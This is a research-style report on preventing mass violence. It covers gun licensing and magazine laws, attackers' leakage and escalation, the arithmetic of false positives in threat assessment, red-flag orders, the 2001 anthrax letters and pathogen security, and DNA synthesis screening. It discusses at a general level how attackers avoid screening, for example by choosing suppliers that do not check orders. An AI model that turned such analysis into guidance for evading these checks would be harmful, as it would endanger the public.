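In *Evidence concerning the regulation of firearms design, sale, and carrying* (2020), Daniel Webster and colleagues used FBI and other data on fatal mass shootings in each state from 1984 to 2017. After adjusting for other differences between states, they found that handgun licensing was associated with 56 per cent fewer of these shootings. Comprehensive background checks without licensing had no significant association with mass shootings, and neither did laws that bar people with violent misdemeanours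 from having guns, according to Insurance Journal's *Firearm Purchaser Licensing Laws Linked To Fewer Fatal Mass Shootings* (2020). But the study included killings at home, and public attacks make up only 18 per cent of mass shootings in the research that Kane and colleagues review. The licensing result may therefore reflect family killings more than public attacks like the one in Buffalo.

Michael Siegel and colleagues avoided that problem by studying only public mass shootings, from 1976 to 2018. The odds of one occurring in a given year were 60 per cent lower in states that required a permit. Few states adopted or repealed permit laws in that period, however, so the comparison is largely between states that also differed in other ways, such as how many people owned guns.

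Licensing might work better than wider background checks for several reasons. Webster told Spokane Public Radio (2022) that an applicant has to "directly apply and engage with law enforcement", which may put off someone with violent plans. Siegel and colleagues, quoted in Palo Alto University's *Don't Shoot*, suggest that permits make guns costlier to obtain in both legal and illegal markets. Private sellers can also skip a background check with little risk that anyone will notice.

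Licensing officials don't seem to refuse many more people than instant checks do, at least in most states. State agencies refused 4.4 per cent of applications for purchase permits in 2021, compared with 1.7 per cent of instant checks, but without Illinois, the figures from Davis and colleagues give a refusal rate of 1.7 per cent for permits too. Local agencies, which handle permits in some other states, refused 5 per cent. If licensing prevents attacks, it may do so partly by discouraging people from applying.

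Licensing also does little good if nobody takes the guns of people who were licensed by mistake. In 2014 Illinois issued a gun owner's card to Gary Martin, who had a felony conviction in Mississippi. Officials found the conviction only when he later submitted fingerprints for a concealed-carry permit. They revoked his card, but nobody took his pistol, and in 2019 he used it to kill five people at his workplace in Aurora.

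### Limits on magazine size

A magazine holds a gun's ammunition, and several states ban those that hold more than a certain number of rounds, often ten. A gunman who wants to fire 90 shots has to reload twice with 30-round magazines and eight times with ten-round ones. Each pause gives people a few seconds to run or fight back. In Tucson, Arizona, in 2011, bystanders overpowered Jared Loughner as he tried to reload after emptying a 33-round magazine. But a practised shooter can reload quickly or switch guns, and more than half of public mass shooters bring more than one.

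Siegel and colleagues found that public mass shootings in states with magazine bans had 38 per cent fewer deaths and 77 per cent fewer non-fatal injuries. A 38 per cent reduction from the average of about seven deaths per attack would save between two and three lives. Webster and colleagues found 48 per cent fewer fatal mass shootings in states with bans. Part of that difference could come from the definition of a fatal mass shooting, since an attack that kills three people instead of four is not counted.

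The federal government banned the sale of new large magazines and many semi-automatic "assault weapons" from 1994 to 2004, but people could keep and resell the ones they already had. *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, cites a government-funded 1997 study that found no reduction in gun murders with several victims. It also quotes the criminologist James Alan Fox, who wrote in 2012 that mass killers find the means "no matter what laws or other impediments" the state puts in their way. Fox later co-wrote the study by Siegel and colleagues and *Public Mass Shootings* (Lundberg, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 study extrapolated earlier trends and estimated that the federal ban prevented up to five public mass shootings while it was in force. An estimate that small is very sensitive to the assumed trend.

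### Whether to act on the buyer's record, the purchase or the weapon

The research organisation RAND (2026) published the fifth and final edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* in January. The report covers 207 studies and rates evidence, from weakest to strongest, as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. The ratings in the table draw on Napoletano's (2026) *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* and on the passages that NRA-ILA quotes.

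| Measure | Evidence that it reduces homicide | Evidence that it reduces mass shootings |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by licensed dealers | Moderate (gun homicides) | Inconclusive |
| Checks on private sales | Moderate (all homicides) | Inconclusive |
| Permit to purchase | Limited | Limited |
| Magazine limits | Inconclusive | Limited |
| Assault weapon bans | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The best evidence for reducing ordinary homicide is for checks on records, while the measures with any positive rating against mass shootings apply to the purchase or the weapon. This fits what is known about the attackers, since many people who commit ordinary gun crimes have records of serious trouble that help to identify them. Many mass shooters have no disqualifying record, but a magazine limit applies to them too, without anyone having to predict which buyers are dangerous. Magazine limits probably matter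 less for ordinary homicide because few of those attacks involve more than ten shots.

The contrast is only suggestive. "Limited" is RAND's weakest positive rating, and RAND's Rosanna Smart told The Trace (2024) that weak evidence doesn't mean a law is ineffective, so universal checks may prevent some mass shootings even if the studies were too small to detect the effect. RAND's moderate rating for private-sale checks is hard to reconcile with the results from Maryland and Pennsylvania. Enforcement may explain some of the disagreement, since checks achieve less when sellers can easily avoid them.

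Limits on weapons also have gaps. The rifle Gendron bought complied with New York law because a lock held a ten-round magazine in place. He removed the lock and used 30-round magazines, which New York bans but shops in neighbouring Pennsylvania can sell. A state's limit is easier to evade when the next state has none, and the many large magazines already in circulation would weaken even a national ban for years.

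If the associations that Siegel and colleagues found were entirely causal, a state that introduced both permits and magazine limits would have about 40 per cent as many attacks, each with 62 per cent as many deaths, so total deaths would fall by about three quarters. This is an optimistic reading of uncertain studies, but such a reduction would be a great success against attacks that kill seven people on average. With a weapon that could kill thousands at once, the same reduction in the number of attacks would still leave a serious risk, and there may be no equivalent of a magazine limit to reduce the deaths in each attack.

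## Warning signs before mass attacks: escalation, disclosed plans and false alarms

Before the Buffalo shooting, staff at Payton Gendron's school had seen a warning sign that his background check could not reveal. Cases like his support the best argument for everyday defences against mass violence, which is that many attackers first commit smaller offences or tell someone their plans, so a teacher, relative or police officer dealing with a lesser problem may notice them in time. But far more people do these things and never attack anyone.

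### Attackers who tell someone beforehand

*The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) defined *leakage* as communicating to a third party "an intent to do harm to a target". The third party may be a friend, a psychiatrist, the readers of a blog or, in recent cases, the company behind a chatbot. A direct threat to the target is a separate warning sign, and is much rarer than leakage in some kinds of attack. Meloy and O'Toole cite two studies covering 58 people who attacked public figures, none of whom had directly threatened the target or the police beforehand.

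In 1966 Charles Whitman told a university psychiatrist in Texas that he had fantasised about going up the campus tower and shooting people with a deer rifle. Five months later he did it and killed 14 people. The psychiatrist had not reported the remark, and explained afterwards that other students often said similar things.

Several studies have counted how many attackers disclosed their plans beforehand. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) used the Violence Project's database. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), written for the FBI, used police files. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers attacks that harmed at least three people, whatever the weapon. *Are the Deadliest Mass Shootings Preventable?* (Lankford, Adkins and Madfis,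 2019) examined the 15 deadliest American public shootings in a 20-year period. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied lone terrorists, including some who had only planned an attack.

| Study | Attackers | Share who disclosed something |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 public mass shooters, 1966–2019 | 46.5% told someone they intended harm |
| Silver and colleagues | 63 active shooters, 2000–2013 | 56% leaked an intent to harm someone |
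| U.S. Secret Service | 180 mass attackers, 2016–2020 | 66% made threats or other worrying statements |
| Lankford and colleagues | 15 deadliest shootings, 1998–2018 | 87% expressed violent thoughts or intentions |
| Gill and colleagues | 119 lone terrorists | 64% had family or friends who knew of their intent |

Much of the variation comes from differences in definitions and samples. Silver and colleagues used only cases with detailed police files, and these attacks killed more people than those they left out. Gill and colleagues included people whom the police had caught while planning, and plotters who talk are easier to catch. The Violence Prevention Project now reports that 66 per cent of mass shooters leaked their plans, up from the 48 per cent that the National Institute of Justice reported from the same database in 2022. The database has grown by only about 30 shooters since then,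 too few to explain the rise even if all of them leaked, so the researchers presumably found new evidence about older cases or changed how they count.

Disclosures are also often too vague to act on. Of the 79 shooters who leaked their intent in the study by Peterson and colleagues, 35 threatened a shooting and the other 44 threatened violence more generally, so about one in five of all the mass shooters studied gave a specific warning. The Secret Service found that 41 of its 180 attackers had threatened the people or group they later attacked, but only 16 of them said where they would do it and 14 said when. Thirty-six attackers said or did something worrying in the two hours before the attack, when there was little time to respond.

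Young attackers are the most promising group for prevention. Twelve of the 13 people who attacked primary and secondary schools leaked their plans, mostly to friends, girlfriends or acquaintances. Peterson and colleagues think leakage is often a cry for help, because shooters who had been suicidal or had received counselling were more likely to leak. They found no such link with fame-seeking after adjusting for other factors. If they are right, automatic expulsion or arrest could discourage other students from disclosing their plans.

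Someone also has to report the warning signs. In the FBI study, someone had reported the shooter to the police in 41 per cent of cases, but in 54 per cent at least one person who had noticed a warning sign did nothing. The Secret Service judged that 116 of the attackers it studied had behaved in ways that called for an immediate response, and in 39 of these cases nobody told anyone who could respond.

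### Escalation from smaller offences

Unlike leakage, which reveals what someone intends, escalation is a history of lesser offences that ends in a mass attack. In November 2020 a man used someone else's account to buy $57 worth of burgers and corn dogs from a fast-food restaurant. The account's owner complained, staff traced the man's vehicle from the transaction records, and the police arrested him that night. He posted $150 bail the next day. Two days later he set fire to a truck outside the same restaurant and shot four people, killing two. The defences against fraud had worked well, but nothing about the stolen food suggested that he was planning a massacre.

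Criminal histories are common among attackers. Of the 180 attackers the Secret Service studied, 64 per cent had been arrested or charged before, and 38 per cent had been arrested or charged for a violent offence. It found a history of domestic violence in 41 per cent, although only 16 per cent had faced charges for it. The National Institute of Justice gives 27.9 per cent for domestic violence among public mass shooters. Silver and colleagues found criminal convictions in 35 per cent of adult shooters, but few for violence. Convictions are rarer than arrests, which explains some of the difference from the Secret Service's 64 per cent. A U.S. Secret Service (2025) case study of the Sutherland Springs shooting examines the link between domestic violence and mass attacks.

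Very few people with a criminal record carry out a mass attack. By a common estimate, at least 70 million Americans have a record. The Secret Service counted 115 attackers with a record over a five-year period, or about one in 600,000 people with one. Among the roughly 180 million adults without a record, about 65 carried out an attack, or one in 2.8 million. People with a record were therefore between four and five times as likely to carry out an attack. Some of the difference arises because nearly all attackers are men, who are also more likely to have a record. Robert Brame and colleagues (2014) estimated that 38 per cent of white men and 49 per cent of Black men in the United States had been arrested by the age of 23.

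Domestic violence is a stronger signal, though still a weak one. Even if only 10 million Americans have ever assaulted a partner or relative, which is probably much too low, the 73 attackers with that history in the Secret Service's study would be just one in 137,000 of them over five years. A police force that treated every violent husband as a future mass murderer would almost always be wrong. It would still have good reason to take his guns, because Americans kill well over 1,000 of their partners each year, while the mass attacks in the study killed about 100 people a year. Enforcing domestic violence laws is therefore worthwhile even if it never stops a massacre.

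### How many harmless people a good test would flag

In a population of 10 million with ten future attackers, a test that catches 90 per cent of the attackers and flags 0.1 per cent of harmless people would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 harmless people (*false positives*). Only about one flagged person in 1,100 would be an attacker.

In general, if there are *A* attackers among *N* people, and the test flags a share *s* of attackers and a share *f* of everyone else, the chance that a flagged person is an attacker is *sA*/(*sA* + *f*(*N* − *A*)). The chance is low in this example because *N* is a million times larger than *A*. Lankford and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than a million people for every public mass shooter, so the example does not exaggerate how rare attackers are.

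Later stages of review can greatly narrow the group. Suppose investigators first check records, which keeps 90 per cent of the remaining attackers under review and clears 95 per cent of the harmless people. They then interview everyone who is left, which keeps 80 per cent of the remaining attackers and clears 90 per cent of the remaining harmless people.

| After this stage | Attackers under review | Harmless people under review | Attackers missed so far | Chance that a person under review is an attacker |
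|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial test | 9 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Records check | 8.1 | 500 | 1.9 | 1 in 63 |
| Interviews | 6.5 | 50 | 3.5 | 1 in 9 |

If a records check takes two hours and a set of interviews takes 40, the whole process needs about 40,000 hours, or some 22 investigators working for a year, which is affordable. But the investigators look into the lives of 10,000 harmless people, question roughly 500 of them, and miss more than a third of the attackers. Eight out of nine people still under review at the end are harmless, far too many to justify locking them all up.

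No known test is as good as the one in this example. A system that starts from reports of leakage can find only attackers who reveal their plans to someone who reports them. If half of attackers leak and someone reports half of those, the first stage finds 2.5 attackers out of ten, and the same two reviews reduce that to fewer than two.

The example also treats errors at each stage as independent, but someone who hides his intentions well may get through several stages. The FBI investigated Omar Mateen for ten months after people reported his claims of links to terrorist groups. He told agents he had lied to scare his co-workers, and the agents found no terrorist connections. In 2016 he killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Before the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas, which killed 23, the attacker's mother called the police because she worried that her son was too immature for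 the rifle he had bought. She said he had made no threats, and the officer didn't take her name or her son's.

Investigators might have handled both cases better, and Lankford and colleagues conclude that most of the 15 deadliest shootings were preventable. They note that someone had reported 80 per cent of the attackers to the police for concerning behaviour. But these reports include Dylann Roof's arrests for drug possession and trespassing, and an old tip that another attacker was planning a bank robbery. Police had received information about an attacker's interest in killing people in only 47 per cent of cases. Even these reports look clearer in hindsight than they did among many similar ones. The Secret Service reported 10,000 threat cases against government officials in 2026, up 40 per cent on the same period a year earlier, according to Straight Arrow News' *The Secret Service has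 a new problem* (2026).

### What threat assessment can do with an uncertain warning

*Threat assessment* means judging in a structured way, usually as a team, whether a particular person is moving towards violence, and then taking steps to manage the risk. A school team might talk to a student who has made a threat, ask his friends and parents about it, find out whether he can get a gun, and arrange counselling or call the police. It can also look for behaviour rarer than angry talk, such as researching a target or practising an attack.

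Some warning behaviours help to separate attackers from people who worry others but don't attack. In 2014 Meloy and colleagues compared nine German school shooters with 31 other students who had made threats but had no intention of acting. Five warning behaviours were more common among the shooters, including planning, a growing fixation and identification with earlier attackers. Leakage, or disclosing plans to others, was not one of the five, which is unsurprising because the comparison students had come to notice by making threats. The sample is very small, but Meloy and O'Toole warned that most research on leakage has no comparison group.

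The Secret Service says that threat assessment is meant to identify and help people at risk, not to predict who will attack. This aim makes false positives easier to accept. Suppose a team offers $500 worth of help to each of the 10,000 people flagged by the initial test, and this diverts one attacker in ten. The programme costs about $5 million and prevents 0.9 attacks on average. Mild help can be worthwhile even if only one in 1,100 of the people flagged would attack, but detention cannot be justified at those odds. The programme is less attractive if the "help" is mostly surveillance or leaves a mark on a student's record.

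Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2012) tested threat assessment in a randomised trial at 40 schools in Virginia, covering 201 students who had made threats. Students in schools that used it were about four times as likely to receive counselling and about a third as likely to receive a long suspension. This is good evidence that the method makes schools less punitive, but little evidence about whether it prevents mass attacks, which are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of schools to detect a change.

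### Red-flag orders

A red-flag order, formally an extreme risk protection order, lets a court temporarily take guns from someone who poses a danger and bar them from buying more. More than 20 states have such laws. Police can apply for an order, and in many states relatives can too. A judge can usually issue a short order at once and then holds a hearing, after which the judge can issue a longer order lasting up to a year. The person need not have committed a crime, so a court can act on warnings that a background check misses.

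April Zeoli and colleagues (2022) examined 6,787 applications for extreme risk protection orders in six US states and found that 662 (about 10 per cent) followed a threat to kill at least three people. Schools were the most common target. The study described how people used the orders but did not test whether the orders prevented attacks.

Garen Wintemute and colleagues (2019) followed up 21 California cases involving threats of a mass shooting and found that none of the threatened shootings had taken place by the time they finished the study. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the orders work, because most people who make such threats never carry them out. If one in 100 would have attacked without an order, there would be an 81 per cent chance of seeing no attacks among 21 people even if the orders did nothing. Among 662 people with the same risk, that chance would be only about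 0.1 per cent, so a careful follow-up of the larger group could be much more informative. The hard part would still be estimating how many of those people would have attacked without an order.

The evidence is stronger for suicide, which is much more common. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2017) estimated that Connecticut's gun-removal law prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 seizures. As with domestic violence, the case for acting doesn't depend on correctly identifying a future mass killer.

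### Why averted attacks are hard to count

Studies of completed attacks leave out the successes of threat assessment, and studies of averted attacks leave out its failures. *New Secret Service Report Analyzes Averted Attacks* announced the U.S. Secret Service's first study of averted attacks. In 82 per cent of the school plots examined, the plot was discovered because someone who learned of the plotter's statements reported them. The share may be different for all school plots, because the study could not include plots that nobody noticed and that the student later abandoned.

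Counting averted attacks also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Police may find a student with a list of names, a map of the school and access to his father's rifle. He might have attacked the next day, lost his nerve, or never meant to do it. An official who helped to stop him has an obvious incentive to assume he would have attacked, as does a defence lawyer to call the plan a fantasy.

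The best recent American count comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Kane (2026), in *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States*, recorded 2,976 premeditated attacks from 2023 to 2025, including failed and foiled ones. According to HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S*, 42.3 per cent of plots were foiled, often because relatives or other members of the community told the police. Nearly half of the perpetrators intended to hurt or kill at least four people. These figures suggest that tips often matter. But the database mixes terrorism with hate crimes and school and workplace violence, so 42.3 per cent is not the share of would-be massacres that tips prevent.

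The Department of Homeland Security stopped funding the database in March 2025, and START's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that subscriptions and licence fees now pay for it.

### The Las Vegas shooting

On 1 October 2017 Stephen Paddock, a 64-year-old gambler, fired more than 1,000 rounds from his hotel room into the crowd at a music festival in Las Vegas. He killed 58 people that night, and two more later died of their injuries. Of the 15 shootings Lankford and colleagues studied, this was the only one in which they found neither leakage nor an earlier report to the police. Paddock's partner said he had told her nothing of his plans. He often complained of pain and tiredness, and his doctor thought he might have bipolar disorder, but many people fit that description. The FBI's behavioural analysts reported in 2019 that they found no single clear motive.

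His purchases were the most visible sign. He legally bought more than 50 guns in the year before the attack, most of them rifles. Federal rules require dealers to report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days, but no such rule covered rifles in Nevada. A report might have led an officer to visit him, but the officer would probably have found a prosperous man with no criminal record and a lot of legal guns, like many collectors.

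Paddock caused about a fifth of all the deaths in the 15 shootings. Even if a large share of attackers give some warning, defences that depend on leakage can therefore miss the one who kills the most people.

### Whether more capable attackers leak less

Studies of mass shooters mostly suggest that more capable attackers are more likely to disclose their plans. Shooters who leaked their plans killed 8.5 people on average, compared with 6.1 for those who didn't, according to Peterson and colleagues. Of the 46 shooters who had planned extensively, 30 (65 per cent) leaked, compared with about 40 per cent of the rest. The link with planning largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Reporters and police also investigate the deadliest attacks more thoroughly, so they find more of the attackers' old remarks and posts.

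Planning a shooting also takes much less skill than making a biological weapon, and someone can plan carefully without being good at keeping secrets. Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, was more disciplined. He posted less in the week before the attack and nothing the day before, according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*. His only clear leakage was a post about a minute before he went in, which left almost no time for a moderator to act, even one who read it immediately.

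State-backed attackers are even less like the people in these studies, most of whom acted alone and many of whom were suicidal or had a personal grievance. A trained operative has less reason to cry for help, and his sponsor wants secrecy, so he would probably leak less to friends and strangers. This is an inference from motives that samples of American mass shooters can't test. A state programme also involves more people, though, and any of them might talk or defect. An intelligence agency with informants may hear about that, but a school, an employer or a company's abuse team probably won't.

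## The 2001 anthrax letters: professional norms, trusted insiders and control of materials

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a respected scientist who had worked in the US Army's biodefence laboratory since 1980. If the FBI was right, the attacker belonged to a profession with strong norms against such attacks and worked daily with colleagues who could have noticed that something was wrong.

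### The letters and the investigation

The dead were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The Postal Service had to close two large sorting centres, one for more than two years and the other for more than three.

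Investigators considered more than 1,000 possible suspects. The best known in the early years was Steven Hatfill, an innocent man who had worked at the same Army institute. Numerous people had told the FBI that they suspected him, and in August 2002 the public learned that he was a "person of interest". The FBI later ruled him out because he had never had access to the batch of spores it identified as the source. In 2008 the government paid him $5.82 million to settle a lawsuit, as Scientific American's *Government scientist accused of masterminding 2001 anthrax mailings dies in apparent suicide* reported.

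By 2007 genetic tests had led the FBI to a flask in Ivins's care. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no jury heard the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

In September 2008 the FBI asked for an independent review of the laboratory work. A committee of outside scientists found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt and did not assess the rest of the case against him, such as his late hours in the laboratory before each mailing. Some former colleagues still believe he was innocent. The overall case seems fairly strong, but nobody tested it in court, so any lesson drawn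 from his behaviour is uncertain.

### How norms work among scientists

A scientist's career depends almost entirely on other scientists, who make hiring decisions, write references, review papers and grant applications, and choose collaborators. Someone with a reputation for careless or dishonest work gradually loses all this support, often without any formal finding, because a laboratory head needs no proof to turn down a collaboration.

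People who work with dangerous pathogens also watch each other for their own safety. W. Russell Byrne, who once headed Ivins's division, said in an interview in *The Bruce Ivins I Knew* (Moughty, 2011) that a colleague's badly run experiment could expose everyone who walked into the room, so people wanted to hear about mistakes. Ivins, whom the FBI later blamed for the letters, had enforced these norms on others. Byrne first came across him because Ivins had complained about one of Byrne's experiments, calling it a "runaway train".

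The deterrent effect of professional norms can be modelled like the eBay seller's choice. Suppose a scientist would gain *G* from secret wrongdoing, colleagues would find out with probability *q*, and he would then lose a career worth *S* to him. Fear for his reputation stops him if *qS* is greater than *G*. This works well for a young researcher who wants 30 more years in the field and whose colleagues check his results, but badly when *q* is small because everyone trusts the scientist, or when *S* is small because his career is ending anyway.

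Most scientists presumably never make this calculation, because they have absorbed the norm and would be horrified by the idea of an attack even if they were certain to get away with it. Reputation matters for the few whose conscience doesn't stop them, so *q* and *S* need to be large for them.

### An insider in good standing

Ivins's colleagues trusted him. Jeffrey Adamovicz, who supervised him, told Moughty that Ivins was "well respected by everybody in the lab". People explained his odd habits as "just Bruce", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clashing portraits of anthrax suspect*. After the letters arrived, he was one of about 80 scientists who helped analyse the spores. In 2003 his work on vaccine production earned him the Defense Department's highest honour for civilian employees, according to Physics Today's *Scientist linked to 2001 anthrax attacks commits suicide*.

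He also broke the rules without losing that trust. After anthrax leaked in his office in December 2001, he tried to clean it up himself with bleach instead of reporting it. He admitted this in April 2002, when the institute found contamination outside a secure area, but kept his access to dangerous pathogens until November 2007. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) suggests several possible reasons. His superiors may not have known about his psychiatric treatment, his co-workers may have been reluctant to report him, and the FBI may not have wanted to alert him.

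Trust of this kind is usually sensible. A laboratory whose staff treated one another as potential murderers would get little done, and nearly all their suspicion would be misplaced. But a good reputation lowers *q* for the rare person who doesn't deserve it.

Concern for his standing may even have been part of Ivins's motive. Prosecutors argued that his life's work on an anthrax vaccine seemed likely to fail and that he faced growing public criticism. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, asked by a federal judge to review his medical records, concluded that he wanted revenge, a greater sense of his own importance and a way to rescue his research, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. An anthrax attack would make a vaccine look urgent. This motive is an inference, because Ivins never confessed. If it is correct, his wish to remain important in his field increased *G*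 as well as *S*.

### People with nothing left to lose, and people who never joined

By the summer of 2008 Ivins had lost his access to the laboratory and expected criminal charges. That July he made threats in a group therapy session, and doctors had him committed to hospital. He had promised to go out in a "blaze of glory", and the panel concluded that only being committed prevented him from carrying out a mass shooting (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). Nobody can be sure that he would have carried it out. But professional disapproval clearly had little influence on him by then, and he was detained because he had told people who were willing to report him and able to have him committed.

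Outsiders have no scientific reputation to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited trained scientists, but their standing depended on the sect's leader rather than their former profession. Scientific norms can still hinder an outsider who needs help from people who hold them. A supplier may refuse to sell to him, for example, or an expert may wonder why he is asking.

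### The warnings about Ivins

At least one scientist noticed trouble with Ivins decades before the letters. Nancy Haigwood met him at the University of North Carolina in the 1970s, and he became fixated on her and her college sorority. Someone stole the notebook that held the only copy of her research data. In 1982 someone painted the sorority's name on her fence and her fiancé's car. She told the police that she suspected Ivins, but she doesn't think they ever investigated. He later admitted the theft and the vandalism to the FBI, according to *Nancy Haigwood* (Moughty, 2011).

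After the attacks, the American Society for Microbiology told its members that a microbiologist was probably responsible and asked them to think of possible suspects. CBS News reported that Haigwood gave the FBI Ivins's name in early 2002. Agents followed up in 2006, according to a newspaper account quoted in emptywheel's *Anthrax Again* (2009). A psychiatrist who had treated Ivins in the late 1970s had also immediately wondered whether he was responsible.

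This is evidence that people around an insider can recognise danger, but the suspicions about Hatfill came from the same sort of source. If one of 1,000 possible suspects is guilty, and a tip makes someone's guilt ten times as likely, there is still about a 99 per cent chance that he is innocent. A tip like Haigwood's justified a prompt and discreet investigation, which the FBI failed to carry out. At those odds, the tips about Hatfill could not justify the years of public suspicion they led to.

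The behavioural panel was more confident. *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (Ryan, 2011) reports its finding that information which should have disqualified Ivins was "readily available in the medical record". But the panel was studying the file of one man the government had already accused. A reviewer reading thousands of files in 1980, with no attack to explain, would probably have found it much harder to decide whom to disqualify. The panel's chairman had also advised the FBI during the investigation, and an article carried by The Hospitalist criticised the panel for an apparent conflict of interest.

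### Registration, security checks and reliability programmes

American controls on dangerous pathogens existed before the letters but were much weaker. A 1996 law required laboratories to register to transfer listed pathogens. In 2002 Congress extended registration to laboratories that merely possess them, and required everyone with access to pass an FBI *security risk assessment*. Federal inspectors visit the laboratories and can suspend their registration.

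The security risk assessment has much the same weakness as a gun background check, because both mostly search records for disqualifying events, and their lists of events are very similar. Ivins kept his access for years under this system. He had received psychiatric treatment, but voluntary treatment did not disqualify him.

A *personnel reliability programme* tries to fill this gap by judging the person as well as the record. The US military developed the idea for people who handle nuclear weapons and later applied it to its biological laboratories. Officials interview each candidate, review medical records and test for drugs. Supervisors must then keep watching for changes, such as heavy drinking or erratic behaviour, and can withdraw access while someone investigates.

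The case against Ivins led to calls for stricter checks. A federal panel recommended repeating the security risk assessment every three years instead of every five, and adding some mental health indicators that the FBI was not allowed to consider, according to a news report carried by Rutgers NJMS. One of the behavioural panel's 14 recommendations was that anyone who wants a security clearance should have to consent to the release of medical records, The Washington Times (2011) reported. In 2012 the government adopted the three-year interval and created a top tier of pathogens. Laboratories that hold these must assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and must keep assessing them afterwards.

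### Whether these controls work and what they cost

Nobody has shown that reliability programmes prevent attacks, and with about one such attack in several decades, it is hard to see how anyone could. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a compulsory national programme because it found too little evidence of effectiveness to justify the burden on laboratories. It preferred to strengthen scientists' own sense of responsibility.

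Screening for mental illness could do harm. Suppose that 10,000 people work with listed pathogens, a fifth of them have had psychiatric treatment, and one is a future attacker. Excluding everyone who had been treated would remove 2,000 people, nearly all harmless, and would still miss an attacker who had never been treated. It would also give scientists a reason to avoid treatment. Ivins's record of theft, vandalism and harassment would have been much better grounds for concern than a diagnosis, but Haigwood and the police had the evidence and his employer did not.

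The inspections have a mixed record. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland discovered that an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent it live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to be dead. The laboratory had been making this mistake for about a decade. Army investigators who visited that August found contamination outside the containment area, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reinspected the laboratory and suspended its registration within days, according to the U.S. Army's *Dugway Proving Ground Anthrax Shipment AR 15-6*. Inspectors could suspend the laboratory's registration once they knew about the problem, but years of registration had not revealed it. These were accidents, and a careful thief would presumably be harder to catch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also reported in 2017 that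 the agencies responsible for inspections run some of the regulated laboratories themselves.

The evidence about the cost is better. M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws with publications on a bacterium that the laws did not cover. Research on the listed pathogens did not shrink, because funding rose sharply after 2001, and the number of authors and institutions grew. But the research cost two to five times as much per published paper, and scientists left the field faster. The rules were probably not the only reason for the higher cost, because a sudden increase in funding can also raise the cost per paper. Even part of that increase is a large expense, and nobody has measured the benefit of these defences.

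The government has kept adding formal duties. A July 2026 policy makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing and reporting high-risk research, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### DNA synthesis: a norm that is becoming a rule

Access controls protect existing stocks of a pathogen, but laboratories can also send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. In *synthesis screening*, the company's software compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy anything the software flags.

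Companies began screening orders before any law required it. Concern grew after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and by the middle of the decade private groups had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. Membership is good for a company's reputation, and Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron calls itself a "proud member" in *Sequence Screening*. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

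When screening is a voluntary norm, companies that pay for it have to compete with rivals that don't, and an attacker can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened perfectly, someone who ordered from one at random would have an 80 per cent chance of being caught, but someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid being caught by ordering from one of those. This explains two of the goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), published by the funder Sentinel Bio. One is for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and the other is for enough secrecy that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

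The US government has tried to solve the first problem by attaching a condition to its research funding. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) was to require anyone with federal research funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen. It relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. In May 2025, days after the requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, a deadline they missed by 15 months.

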